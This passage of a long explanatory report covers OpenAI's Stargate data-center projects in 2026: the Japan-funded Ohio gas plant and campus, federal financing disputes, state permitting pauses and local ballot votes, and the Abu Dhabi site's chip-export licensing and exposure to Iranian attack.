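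The federal government mostly contributes help that only a government can give. It "intends, where feasible" to arrange federal land, water and power for the projects, look for customers, and speed up regulatory approval. A project the president selects can therefore expect several kinds of federal help together, which an ordinary developer would have to seek one at a time.

#### What it means that a president chooses

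Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, wrote that Trump would "literally direct these investments", according to Fibre2Fashion. Congress normally decides how much the federal government spends and on what, but this money comes from Japan, so the president can decide where it goes without asking Congress for it. Mireya Solís of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told Gearino that she knew of no precedent for such terms.

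The memorandum lists favored industries, including energy and AI, but sets no criteria that a project must meet. Neither government has to put forward any particular proposal, and the document gives third parties no rights. A company can lobby for the money, but it can't demand a hearing or appeal the decision if the president prefers a competitor.

Not all of the choices so far have favored SoftBank. Marshall and Camacho (2026) reported in *Details emerge about US-Japan deal’s massive gas, nuclear AI projects* that the energy company NextEra announced $33 billion of gas plants in Texas and Pennsylvania under the same agreement, and that GE Vernova and Hitachi are to spend up to $40 billion on small nuclear reactors in Tennessee and Alabama. But in *Trump-Backed Gas Project Has Competitors Rattled Over Risks*, Dlouhy and Malik (2026) described the Ohio plant as a risk for developers outside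 the agreement that hope to supply the same region without the same political support.

The president's power to choose investments is also limited in time, because they are to be made by 19 January 2029, the last full day of Trump's term. The memorandum isn't legally binding, and either country can leave it at any time by giving written notice. Gregory Auclair of the Peterson Institute for International Economics thought the early deadline made Japan more likely to pay, but told Gearino that "all bets are off" once a new administration arrives.

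The tariff threat that led Japan to negotiate the agreement weakened three days after the administration announced the Ohio plant, when the Supreme Court ruled against the broad tariffs. Canary Media's *Trump Deal for a $33B Gas Megaplant in Ohio Faces Huge Hurdles* suggested that SoftBank might withdraw if the threat of higher tariffs disappeared. SoftBank hasn't withdrawn, perhaps because the administration began looking for other legal grounds for tariffs, or because SoftBank wants the campus anyway.

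### The campus in Pike County

The Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, near the village of Piketon, enriched uranium from 1956 to 2001, at first for nuclear weapons. The Energy Department manages the 3,700-acre site and is still removing hazardous waste from it. Several earlier promises of new industry there went unfulfilled, and a county commissioner told Gearino that some residents wouldn't believe this one until something happened.

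In February 2026, before the administration had explained the data center, the Commerce Department named a 9.2 GW gas plant near Portsmouth among the first projects Japan would fund. The plant would be the largest in the country, with about the capacity of nine nuclear reactors, according to Bloomberg's *Japan-Built Gas Plant Touted by Trump Would Be US’s Largest* (2026). Canary Media reported that the announcement was unexpected for state and local officials and for PJM Interconnection, which operates the regional grid and has to approve the plant's connection.

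#### The terms of the partnership

On 20 March, Wright and Lutnick broke ground at Piketon with executives from SB Energy and the utility AEP Ohio. Lutnick explained the speed of the negotiations by saying, "We're operating in Trump time." SB Energy planned a 10 GW data center complex and 10 GW of new generation, nearly all of it gas-fired, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy* (2026).

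This time the government asked for something in return. According to a fact sheet from the Department of Energy (2026), SB Energy agreed to:

- help pay for a faster cleanup of the federal site;
- cover $4.2 billion of new transmission lines and substations, which AEP Ohio will build;
- pay for the new power plants and lines whether or not it uses the electricity;
- reduce its demand, or supply backup power to the grid, during emergencies;
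- offer its spare electricity to the grid.

These conditions protect taxpayers and electricity customers, but none reserves computing time for a public body. The department came closest when it wrote that the campus "could support" research on fusion, quantum computing and national defense.

The fact sheet lists no federal loan, grant or guarantee for the data center. Trump directs Japan's $33.3 billion, but that money is for the gas plant, not the data center's buildings or chips.

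#### OpenAI's lease

In March no company had publicly agreed to use the whole campus. OpenAI did so in August, with its 20-year lease for about 8 GW of IT capacity. That is more than the combined total of the six earlier sites with published IT capacity. OpenAI wants the computers for "frontier training" and to meet growing demand for its products. It thanked the administration for helping to redevelop the site.

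OpenAI expects the first 800 MW in 2028. That phase would be two-thirds the size of Abilene if the figure means total power, or nearly as large if it means IT capacity. It can run largely on AEP's existing lines and equipment, so it doesn't depend on the Japanese-funded gas plant being finished first. Later phases need new power plants and transmission lines. OpenAI made the development conditional on permits, environmental reviews and financing. Construction is due to last until 2032, three years into the next president's term.

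#### Federal land, private land and a missed date

It is unclear how much of the campus will stand on federal land. The Energy Department said in March that work would begin on 189 acres of its site. In May, SB Energy applied to Ohio for permission to build on private land outside the federal site. Forster (2026) noted in *A company's plan for a massive data center complex in Pike County* that this part alone would be one of the country's largest data center complexes. The original application covered more than 1,000 acres and described the full 10 GW.

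The published FAST-41 schedule set a target of late December 2026 for completing the main federal reviews. In September the Permitting Council reported that the Army Corps permit would be late because SB Energy had changed the project area to avoid a cultural site. By November the company had cut the area in its application to less than 500 acres, according to *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations* (Forster, 2026). Neither the company nor the Corps told Forster what the cultural site was.

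SB Energy said it still planned 10 GW across several separate projects, not all of which were in the application. It was starting to grade land it already had permits for and expected to begin building the first 800 MW before the end of the year.

Trump's support got the project a lease, a coordinated timetable and close attention from two cabinet secretaries. But the Corps still had to review the effect on streams, wetlands and cultural sites, and the date was pushed back when the plans changed. Ohio must also give its own approvals, and the president has no authority over them.

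### Doubts about the gas plant

Few analysts who have studied the plant expect it to open at full size and on time. They disagree about which obstacle matters most.

Ric O'Connell, director of GridLab, a nonprofit that advises on the electricity grid, objects mainly to the plant's cost. He told Gearino that it would cost $3,586 per kilowatt of capacity, two to three times what an efficient gas plant cost two years earlier. He expects its backers to shrink or cancel it "as soon as Trump's out of power".

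The agreement with Japan makes the cost harder to recover. In the example above, the plant has to produce $6.66 billion of income in its first year to pay Japan on schedule. If it ran 90% of the time, it would generate about 72.5 billion kilowatt-hours, so it would need to earn roughly 9 cents per kilowatt-hour after fuel and running costs. The requirement would fall as Japan got its money back, and Japan could wait for missed payments. But the plant needs a customer who cares more about getting electricity soon than getting it cheaply. AI companies are such customers for now, which is why O'Connell worries about bad investments.

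Dennis Wamsted of the Institute for Energy Economics and Financial Analysis told Canary Media that manufacturers had sold nearly all their gas turbines through 2029 or 2030, and he doubted that SB Energy would ever build a plant this large. A spokesperson for SB Energy said SoftBank had reserved enough turbines from GE Vernova and other suppliers. If true, that would remove one of the biggest obstacles. Timothy Fox of the consulting firm ClearView Energy Partners wanted to know which turbines they were, since a less efficient model would cost more to run for decades.

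The plant would also burn about 1.2 billion cubic feet of gas a day, a fifth of what Ohio produces. The president of the Ohio Gas Association thought there would be enough gas for at least a decade, because the state exports much of what it produces. A new pipeline would still have to bring the gas to Piketon, and higher demand could raise prices. Wright promised that household bills would not go up. Mike Hogan, a former gas plant developer who advises the nonprofit Regulatory Assistance Project, called the idea of protecting consumers from most of the effects "goofy". Both may be partly right, because SB Energy can pay for its own power lines, as Wright said, but can't stop its purchases from affecting the price of gas for everyone else.

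Susan Tierney of the consulting firm Analysis Group found it hard to imagine the plant being finished by January 2029, mainly because of the grid connection and the number of technical problems the developers must solve together. The Energy Department answered such criticism by saying it was "fully committed" to the campus, the project was "shovel-ready", and it already had the first part of Japan's money.

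"Shovel-ready" was an exaggeration in May 2026, when nobody had yet filed an application for the plant. In October PJM said it would study the project, including about 10.2 GW of gas plants (Howland, 2026, *PJM plans to study SoftBank's Ohio AI project under state agreement approach*). By November Ohio regulators were considering a first plant of 1.7 GW, which could emit more than 9 million tons of greenhouse gases a year (Oil & Gas Watch, 2026, *Huge gas power plant and data center planned in southern Ohio*). Under the developer's August schedule, construction would start in early 2027 and the first units would run from the third quarter of 2028.

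A plant of that size would have 18% of the capacity the administration announced. That is still a very large power station, and together with AEP's existing supply it could support the early phases of the campus. The evidence so far supports the analysts' view on the date for the full 9.2 GW, but not yet O'Connell's stronger prediction that the plan will collapse when Trump leaves office.

### The guarantee OpenAI did not get

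OpenAI sought financial support from the federal government as well as land and permits. On 27 October 2025 Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote to the White House science office about a tax credit that returns 35% of the cost of building a chip factory. He asked the government to extend the credit to AI data centers, AI server manufacturers, and suppliers of grid equipment such as transformers. If the credit had covered the entire Abilene site, at an estimated cost of $31.2 billion, it would have been worth nearly $11 billion. Lehane also proposed grants, loans and loan guarantees for manufacturers of grid equipment and materials.

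The letter drew little attention until 5 November, when Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, discussed how to pay for chips at a Wall Street Journal conference. She suggested that the government might provide a "backstop", a guarantee that would let OpenAI borrow more at lower cost. Critics took this as a request for taxpayers to cover OpenAI's losses. Friar wrote the same night that the word "backstop" had muddied her point and that OpenAI was not seeking one from the government.

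David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI, answered the next day, "There will be no federal bailout for AI." He reasoned that the United States had at least five companies making frontier models and that others would replace any that failed. The White House would instead help with permits and power generation. His reasoning implies that OpenAI is replaceable, a surprising position for an administration whose president had presented the company's project in the Roosevelt Room.

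Altman wrote that day that OpenAI neither had nor wanted government guarantees for its data centers. He said the company had discussed loan guarantees only for chip factories in the United States, which he defended as a way to strengthen the national supply chain. He suggested that governments could instead build and own AI infrastructure, keep the profits, and decide how to use the computing power. He thought a "strategic national reserve of computing power" made sense as long as it served the government rather than private companies.

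Friar's remark and Altman's denial are hard to fully reconcile, since she was talking about financing chips for data centers and he was talking about chip factories. The tax credit for data centers was a separate request, and a bigger one than Altman's post might suggest. Sacks didn't address it, and he could not have granted it, since extending the credit to new kinds of projects would ordinarily take an act of Congress.

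Sacks did not rule out every kind of federal finance. Trump's July order, which allows loans and guarantees for data centers, was still in force. Unlike a bailout, which rescues a failing company, a guarantee helps a healthy one borrow, but the public can end up paying for either.

Nvidia later provided the guarantee for OpenAI's lease in Ohio. By then Trump had directed $33.3 billion of Japanese money to the power plant there, more than the estimated cost of the Abilene campus. The United States did not promise to repay Japan if the plant fails, so Sacks's refusal still stood. But Trump had helped SB Energy finance the electricity, and five months after the groundbreaking the company leased most of the campus to OpenAI.

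## What states, counties and voters can still block

American law leaves most of the approvals a data center needs to states, counties and cities. Trump could choose a gas plant in Ohio for Japan to fund, but he can't issue its air permit. In 2026 many state and local governments, including Republican-led Texas, became more reluctant to grant approvals.

### Decisions a president cannot make

Federal law sets national standards for air and water pollution, but state agencies usually issue the permits. The Federal Power Act of 1935 largely leaves approving power plants and setting household electricity prices to the states. States also control property taxes and zoning, and they give much of that power to counties and cities.

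| Decision | Who usually makes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning | City or county governments, sometimes voters directly | Grove City, Ohio, now requires a public vote on large projects |
| Air permits | State environmental agencies | Texas approved 620 gas engines for the Shackelford County campus |
| Water permits | State agencies, alongside the Army Corps of Engineers | Ohio found a water filing for the Pike County campus incomplete |
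| Power plants and their fuel supply | State regulators, and whoever owns the land | New Mexico's land commissioner twice blocked a pipeline route |
| Electricity rates and grid costs | State utility commissions | Texas told its regulators to make data centers fund their own connections |
| Local taxes | Counties, cities and school districts, within state law | Pike County published terms for a 15-year exemption |

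The president can open federal land, hurry federal agencies and ask Congress to override the states, but he can't lift a state's restrictions himself. Federal land gives a developer some protection from local zoning, though state pollution rules still generally apply there. In July 2026 New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, paused construction of the largest data centers for a year. Trump criticized her, The Texas Tribune reported, but he would have needed a court or a new law to end the pause.

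States can overrule their own local governments more easily. Texas counties have little authority over land use, and Hood County twice voted down a moratorium in February 2026 after a state senator warned that the county had no power to pass one. Hill County approved one in May, then withdrew it a month later when a developer sued for $100 million. Texas cities have broader powers, and in June San Marcos became the first to adopt a moratorium. So the state government is the main check on a developer in rural areas such as Shackelford County.

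### Texas: a pause that cost OpenAI little

Greg Abbott, Texas's Republican governor, had long courted data centers. In June 2026 he asked the legislature to regulate them, with proposals that included closed-loop water systems, annual reports and an end to their sales-tax exemptions, according to The Real Deal's *Abbott targets data centers with surprise push for statewide regulations* (2026). The legislature doesn't meet until January 2027, so for the rest of the year he had to work through state agencies.

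On 3 August Governor Abbott ordered Texas's utility commission and its grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before any could go ahead. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) put the requests at more than 474 GW, over five times the grid's record demand, and attributed about 90% of the new ones to data centers. Many of these projects will never be built, since developers often apply in several places at once. Abbott wanted to know each project's tax breaks, power and water use, and who owned and controlled it. The state knew very little about any of this. When the utility commission surveyed 377 companies about their data centers' power and water use, 28 answered, according to The Texas Tribune.

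The audit had a large gap, because a campus with its own power plant, like OpenAI's in Shackelford County, doesn't need a grid connection. Sid Miller, the state's agriculture commissioner, called the order "all hat and no cattle".

Abbott closed the gap on 21 September by extending the pause to environmental permits (Cobler, 2026, *Texas pauses environmental permit approval for data centers*). This did affect Shackelford County. VoltaGrid, which supplies the campus's gas engines, had a permit for 709 MW, less than half of what the campus needs. Vantage, the developer, was nevertheless constructing all ten buildings at once (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Just Started Approving Data Center Permits Again*). If the state had refused the second permit, OpenAI could have ended up with finished buildings and power for only some of them.

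Accounts differ on how strictly the agency observed the pause. Two campaign groups, FracTracker and Public Citizen, counted 35 permitting actions in the weeks after Abbott ordered a moratorium (Baddour, 2026, *Texas Continued Permitting Data Centers After Abbott's Pause, Report Finds*). The agency replied that it was complying (Foxhall, 2026, *Watchdog group criticizes TCEQ for advancing data center permits*). Cleanview, which checks the state's permit database daily, saw no new permits for data-center gas plants for almost two months. Both counts could be right, since an agency takes many steps on an application before it issues a permit.

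Abbott lost the November election to Gina Hinojosa, the first Democrat to win the governorship in more than three decades. She had promised a longer pause that would last until the state had stricter rules. But Abbott stays in office until 19 January, and his administration started approving permits again on 16 November. The agency did not announce this, according to Public Citizen's *Lame-Duck Data Center Rush* (2026). The governor's office and the agency confirmed that approvals had resumed when reporters asked.

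VoltaGrid received its second permit on 19 November. It replaces the earlier one and allows 620 engines with 2,582 MW of capacity, as Thomas reported for Cleanview the next day. Epoch AI puts the total power of OpenAI's campus at about 2 GW, so the permit allows for the spare engines an off-grid site needs while others are under repair. Despite the pause, the permit came almost four weeks before 15 December, when the agency had originally expected to issue it.

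Hinojosa has since acknowledged that she can't stop data centers that already have their permits. Texas has permitted about 26 GW of gas plants on data-center sites, and Thomas expected it to permit another 4 to 8 GW before Hinojosa takes office. Most of these plants may take years to build or may never be built. Only about 3 GW was running or under construction in mid-November.

A new pause would hurt developers still waiting for permits. Anthropic's campus south of Dallas is supposed to get 1.6 GW from its own gas plant, but when Thomas wrote, its developer had a permit for only about 490 MW and construction was well under way. OpenAI and Anthropic had taken the same risk, and the timing of one permit determined which of them was safer. The president's support for Stargate doesn't seem to have mattered, since Texas also approved a plant for Elon Musk's SpaceX that week.

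The Texas legislature could make more lasting changes in 2027. A June 2025 law already requires sites that draw 75 MW or more to disclose information and to cut their use when the grid is short of power. The law firm Troutman expects the state's utility commission to ask for broader authority over data centers, and advises investors to check what their contracts provide if the law changes.

### New Mexico: the state as a landowner

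OpenAI's campus in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, which its developers call Project Jupiter, has met protests and lawsuits. Its most effective opponent so far has been the state land commissioner, an elected official who manages state-owned land. The commissioner could hold up the project by blocking the pipeline that its fuel cells need, without ruling on the data center itself.

Lawsuits can also delay a project even if they fail, because lenders dislike putting money into a building whose approvals a judge might cancel.

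Oracle has tried to reduce the opposition by promising renewable power. How much this helps residents depends on whether that power replaces the gas-powered fuel cells or supplements them. If Oracle buys solar power elsewhere to match what the campus uses, total emissions may fall, but the fuel cells and the pipeline will remain.

### Ohio: a water filing and a tax exemption

Pike County's campus has the most federal support of any Stargate site, but it still needs state and county approval. Ohio found one of the project's water filings incomplete. This is a minor obstacle, since the developer can supply what is missing. But the state's review has to wait until it does, and a federal timetable doesn't oblige the state to accept a filing it considers incomplete. States have a stronger power under the Clean Water Act, which bars the Army Corps from issuing a wetlands permit if the state refuses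 to certify that the work meets its water-quality standards.

SB Energy is now building on private as well as federal land, which gives state and local officials more to decide.

Pike County's main bargaining power is over taxes. On 18 November 2026 the county published terms that would exempt the project from property tax for 15 years in return for payments of about $1.5 billion. Spread evenly, the payments would be about $100 million a year, or $3,700 a year for each of the county's roughly 27,000 residents. The total is small for the developers, at about 0.6% of the roughly $250 billion once estimated for the lease and some of the construction.

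Whether the county made a good bargain depends on how much tax it gave up and whether the campus would have come without an exemption. SB Energy had strong reasons to choose Piketon anyway, including federal land, existing power lines and $33.3 billion from Japan for a gas plant. But few poor rural counties can risk refusing an exemption to see whether a developer would leave.

Other Ohio communities have used their powers to keep data centers out. On 3 November data centers were on the ballot in roughly 40 localities across the country, and by the next morning voters had approved about 28 measures against them, according to Gioino (2026), in *The midterms didn’t stop the AI buildout. They simply repriced it*. Eighteen of the municipalities were in Ohio:

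| Place | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Sunbury | Ban on data centers over 25 MW | 79% to 21% |
| Trenton | Ban, in a town where Amazon is already building 250 MW | 80% to 20% |
| Hubbard | Ban; the mayor considers a planned 300 MW project dead | 76% to 24% |
| Perry | Financial guarantees and noise limits for developers seeking tax breaks | 87% in favor |
| Grove City | Public vote on projects over 50 acres, 20 MW or 500,000 gallons of water a day | 55% to 45% |

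Most of the bans apply only above a certain size. Some of the 20 to 30 MW sites that OpenAI was seeking in September would fall under Sunbury's limit, but a gigawatt campus would exceed every size limit in these bans. Hubbard is in the same county as Lordstown, where SoftBank has a delayed Stargate site.

### What residents object to

National polls show opposition similar to these votes. Gallup found that 71% of Americans oppose AI data centers in their area, and the Pew Research Center found that 54% consider data centers mostly bad for the environment. Polls can exaggerate opposition because most respondents have no project nearby and no tax offer to consider. The ballot results better show how people act when they have a real choice, although opponents probably put these questions on the ballot where they expected to win.

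The most common complaint is about electricity bills. A data center can raise them by requiring new power lines that everyone pays for and by competing for a limited supply of electricity and fuel. Developers can solve the first problem by paying for the lines themselves. Building a private plant keeps the campus off the grid but exposes neighbors to noise and exhaust. In Texas, a handful of very large projects would together emit more than 100 million tons of greenhouse gases a year, about as much as a mid-sized industrialized country, according to *Data Center Developers in Texas Plan Massive New Gas Power Projects* (Baddour, 2026).

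Residents also object to secrecy. Floodlight's *This permit, common for dry cleaners, is now being used to build AI power plants* describes how developers in Texas have built large gas plants using minor air permits, which are simple permits designed for small sources of pollution. Many developers also require local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements. Some people learned about a plant only when its exhaust stacks appeared near their homes. Texas approved Abilene's gas plant in six days, which left little time for anyone to object.

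### Jobs and tax income

Susan Kraut, who heads the chamber of commerce in Effingham County, Georgia, argued in a statement published by Data Centre Magazine that OpenAI's Camellia campus there would bring work to local contractors and suppliers, help pay for public services, and reduce the pressure on homeowners. The chamber represents businesses that stand to gain, but her tax argument is plausible. County leaders value Camellia at $20 billion, and a data center adds no children to local schools, so it can pay far more in taxes than it costs the county in services.

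The evidence for lasting jobs is weaker. Abilene needed thousands of construction workers, but running a finished data center takes far fewer people. When Trump promised jobs at the White House, he didn't distinguish between temporary and permanent ones.

Tax breaks can also cancel much of the income. A sales tax exemption is especially valuable because it can cover the chips. At the Texas state rate of 6.25%, exempting the full $40 billion of chips that Oracle considered buying for Abilene would be worth $2.5 billion, which is $1 billion more than Pike County expects to receive over 15 years. Local people may still gain, because the state gives up most of the sales tax while the county and its schools collect the property tax. This helps explain why a governor and a county commissioner can disagree about the same campus.

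### OpenAI's promises

OpenAI began making written commitments before the elections. On 7 August, four days after Abbott ordered the audit, OpenAI (2026) wrote to him that the projects it developed would pay for all the infrastructure they needed, without shifting costs to households or small businesses. It also promised to support new power generation in Texas. In Ohio, it promised to report yearly on local hiring, community investment, water and energy, and to write a Community Compact with residents' help.

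OpenAI published the national version, *Setting a new standard for responsible AI infrastructure*, on 5 November, two days after the elections. The company pledged to pay for the electricity and grid equipment of its campuses, and to post financial guarantees before major spending begins, so that other customers don't pay if it delays or cancels a project. It told Gioino that it had been preparing the document for months and was already making such pledges at its sites. OpenAI also said it would stop using nondisclosure agreements with public officials when discussing future sites, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026).

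The promises address the main complaints, but it is unclear how many campuses they cover. Gioino describes the compact as applying to campuses that OpenAI "owns and operates". Separate developers own nearly all the Stargate campuses, so on a strict reading the pledge to pay for power and grid equipment would cover only Camellia, and OpenAI has yet to settle that campus's ownership. OpenAI could ask its landlords and Oracle to accept the same terms, and in Ohio SB Energy has already agreed to pay for new power lines. But residents elsewhere would have to rely on companies that didn't sign the compact.

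The compact is also voluntary. Perry's voters made financial guarantees a condition of tax breaks, so officials there can deny them to a developer that doesn't provide a guarantee. Guarantees are expensive for a company with OpenAI's credit, which may have to set aside cash or pay a bank to guarantee its obligations.

### The elections and OpenAI's plans for 2027

Democrats won control of the Senate in the midterms, according to projections in ABC News' *OpenAI issues new data center policies after midterm elections* (2026). That makes Congress less likely to override state restrictions on Trump's behalf. The governors' races may matter more. The day after the vote, Thomas estimated that newly elected governors could pause 41% of the country's planned data centers. The figure measures their power and is not a forecast. Projects can also get permits before a new governor takes office, as many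 already have in Texas.

Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026) reported that OpenAI was discussing whether to revise its expectations for 2027 capacity, and linked the talks to victories by candidates who favor restrictions. The same day, Sarah Friar told CNBC that the company would continue its American expansion and keep "building out those relationships with communities". The two accounts are compatible, since a company can keep building while expecting some of the capacity later.

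A new pause in Texas would probably have little effect on OpenAI in 2027. Abilene is already running, and the Shackelford County campus, where the first building should open that year, has its full air permit. The elections threaten later projects more. The Ohio campus needs state approvals for power plants that SB Energy will build over several years. OpenAI has not yet settled the design of its Georgia campus, which it hopes to start powering in 2028.

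## Stargate projects in other countries

OpenAI began its effort to develop Stargate sites in other countries in May 2025, aiming to start with ten projects. It has since pulled back from some of them. The site in Abu Dhabi, in the United Arab Emirates (UAE), went ahead, and its first two buildings were finished by early December 2026.

The US government can block shipments of Nvidia's best chips to this site because sending them to the UAE requires a federal license. Stargate campuses in the US, such as those in Texas, don't need a license to receive the same chips.

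### What OpenAI offers a host country

OpenAI (2025) introduced "OpenAI for Countries" on 7 May 2025 as part of Stargate. The offer has three sides:

- OpenAI helps to build data centers in the country, adapts ChatGPT to local languages and public services, and puts some of its own money into a national start-up fund.
- The host country adds local money to the fund and invests in expanding Stargate worldwide.
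- The US government coordinates with OpenAI on the projects, and decides on export licenses where the chips need them.

The announcement left open who would own the sites. OpenAI has relied on other companies, such as G42 in the UAE and Nscale in Britain, to build them. It would then use the computers much as it uses those it rents in the United States.

OpenAI calls the result "sovereign" because a country's data can stay on computers within its borders. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a forum in Malaysia that "infrastructure is destiny" and that the program would help countries determine their own future in AI, as Fortune (2025) reported. Most governments can't afford to develop a rival to ChatGPT, so a local data center may be the most independence they can get. That independence is limited because OpenAI still owns the models and the host depends on American companies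 for chips and updates.

OpenAI also promised that the program would spread "democratic AI", which it defined partly as preventing governments from using AI to amass control. The program's first partner was the UAE, whose rulers inherit their positions and allow no political parties. In its launch announcement for the Abu Dhabi site, OpenAI spoke of democratic values but did not explain how it would keep the Emirati government from using AI this way.

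### The agreement in Abu Dhabi

On 15 May 2025, Trump and the UAE's president, Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a 5 GW campus covering 10 square miles. G42, an Emirati AI company, would build it and American companies would help operate it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). The two governments reserved its computing power for approved cloud providers and American hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest clouds.

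A week later OpenAI and five partners announced that 1 GW of the campus would become Stargate UAE. They expected the first 200 MW in 2026. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* thanked Trump for "his support in making it possible". The project needed that support because its chips required federal approval.

Middle East AI News' *Tech leaders unite to build Stargate UAE AI hub* gives the division of work:

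| Company | Role |
|---|---|
| G42 | Builds the site |
| OpenAI and Oracle | Operate it |
| Nvidia | Supplies its GB300 systems |
| Cisco | Supplies network equipment and security |
| SoftBank | "Strategic partner", with no stated task |

The partners did not announce who would own the chips. The first American approval to import them went to G42, which suggests that G42 would own at least some of them.

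The first gigawatt will cost $30 billion, according to Reuters' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). That equals Epoch AI's estimate of the typical cost of a gigawatt of total power, including chips.

A gigawatt is far more than the UAE's roughly 11 million people are likely to need. OpenAI hopes to serve people within 2,000 miles of the site, who make up as much as half the world's population. The partners have emphasized inference, which benefits from being close to users. But the finished cluster would be nearly as large as Abilene, where OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra, so it could probably train frontier models too.

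#### The Emirati state on both sides of the deal

Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the UAE's national security adviser and the brother of its president, controls G42. He also chairs MGX, the fund that was to be a founding investor in Stargate LLC. The Abu Dhabi government set up MGX in 2024, with G42 as one of its two founding partners. MGX has since invested in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic.

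A senior Emirati official controls the company building OpenAI's site in Abu Dhabi and chairs a fund that owns part of OpenAI. No American official has a comparable position in Stargate. Of all the sites with the Stargate name, the one in Abu Dhabi comes closest to being owned by a government, in this case the Emirati government.

Abu Dhabi may also become a more important source of cash for OpenAI. According to *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* (Lee, 2026), OpenAI signed agreements there in November 2026 on energy, investment and public services, and funds in the region were reportedly discussing a part in its next financing round. OpenAI had raised only about half of its reduced target for that round. Needing its landlord's relatives and colleagues to buy its shares would weaken OpenAI's position in any dispute with the landlord.

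#### Emirati money for American data centers

In return for the chips, the UAE agreed to pay for data centers in the United States too. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that decides on export licenses, describes a commitment to "make matching investments" in American AI infrastructure (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026).

If the UAE matched the first gigawatt dollar for dollar, it would owe about $30 billion. The full campus would cost about $150 billion at the same price per gigawatt. Neither the bureau's statement nor OpenAI's gives a sum, a deadline or a way to count the money, which makes the promise hard to check.

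The effect of the UAE's matching commitment depends heavily on what counts as a match. In October 2025, for instance, MGX joined a group of investors that agreed to buy Aligned Data Centers, an American developer, for $40 billion. Buying an existing company pays its former owners but adds no computing power unless the new owners build more than the old ones would have. The UAE can still meet its commitment through other companies, but the shelved joint venture is no longer an obvious place to invest.

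### Permission to ship the chips

Trump's visit did not settle the licensing question. The May 2025 agreement was preliminary, and it allowed for hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips, about as many as Stargate UAE alone would need. Each Abilene building holds 50,000 chips on 103 MW, so a gigawatt of IT capacity would support roughly 485,000.

The United States first approved advanced chips for G42 that November, six months after the ceremony (Njaaga, 2025, *Washington bets on UAE as its advanced AI outpost*). Even then, companies could wait months for a license, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US rewards UAE aid in Iran war with expanded access*. Officials disagreed about licenses for companies like G42, partly because such companies might serve Chinese customers.

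On 10 July 2026 the Commerce Department replaced most of this case-by-case review with a list, in a rule published as the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026). An exporter with advanced chips for the UAE now has to go through these steps:

1. Check whether the company receiving the chips is on the list.
2. Check whether every end user of the chips is on it too.
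3. If both are, ship without a license. If either is not, apply for one.
4. In every case, refuse the sale if there are signs that the chips will go to a forbidden user or country.

The list has three groups. The first is the UAE's government agencies, including its armed forces but not state-owned corporations or government contractors. The second is G42 and its cloud subsidiary Core42. The third is American companies operating in the UAE, namely Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). MGX is not on the list, but the department promised to "favorably review" applications that involve it.

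Stargate UAE benefits directly, since its builder and both its operators are on the list. But Washington kept some control. According to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Morgan Lewis, the approval for G42 and Core42 expires after 270 days, on 6 April 2027, unless they "become US companies" or the bureau decides otherwise. The rule doesn't define that phrase, which could mean moving their headquarters or selling a majority stake to Americans, though it would be surprising if Sheikh Tahnoun agreed to such a sale. The two companies can also apply to stay on the list.

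OpenAI and Oracle have no such deadline. If G42's approval lapsed, they might still be able to import chips in their own names, as long as G42 didn't count as the recipient or an end user. That condition could be hard to meet in a building G42 owns.

The rule also moved the UAE into a group of trusted countries that can get many military and industrial goods without a license. The UAE is the only member that doesn't belong to the international export control agreements, Freifeld reported, and neither Israel nor Saudi Arabia is in the group. The Commerce Department justified the upgrade partly by citing the UAE's help in the war against Iran. Access to AI chips had become partly a reward for military support, which a company can't earn by following the rules more carefully.

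Export licenses matter much less for the other countries where OpenAI planned sites. Exporters can generally send AI chips to Britain, Norway or Japan without one. Joe Biden's administration had written a rule that would have limited chip exports to most of the world, but in May 2025 Trump's administration declined to enforce it. In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress that the administration no longer planned a replacement. Access for countries like the UAE therefore depends on separate deals with Washington.

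### Iran's threat to the site

The war that began on 28 February 2026 made data centers in the Gulf military targets. Iran fired missiles and drones at neighbors that host American forces, and in March it damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that analysts saw the strikes as a sign of a new kind of war. In July, satellite images showed damage to two more Amazon sites in Bahrain, and a spokesperson for Iran's Revolutionary Guards called the target an enemy information-processing asset.

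In April Iran's armed forces published a video that named Stargate UAE as a possible target and included a map of its supposed location, captioned "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people familiar with the matter told Reuters that the map was accurate. The site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and had come under attack. Reuters did not report any strike on the campus.

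American backing is part of what makes a site like Stargate UAE a target. Alhurra's *Iran War Poses New Challenges to the Gulf’s Burgeoning AI Industry* reports that Iran justified its attacks on data centers by citing US support for the industry. A US president's visit helped Stargate UAE get its chips, but it also publicized the campus as an American project.

In September six people told Reuters that the UAE was revising its plans and would probably build a network of data centers across the country instead of one 5 GW campus. Officials were considering air defenses, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains. The first gigawatt would stay where it was, with some added protection. G42 said that work was going as planned and that it kept the details under review.

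Spreading the sites out would suit inference and reduce the chance that they all fail at once, but it would make the later phases less suitable for frontier training.

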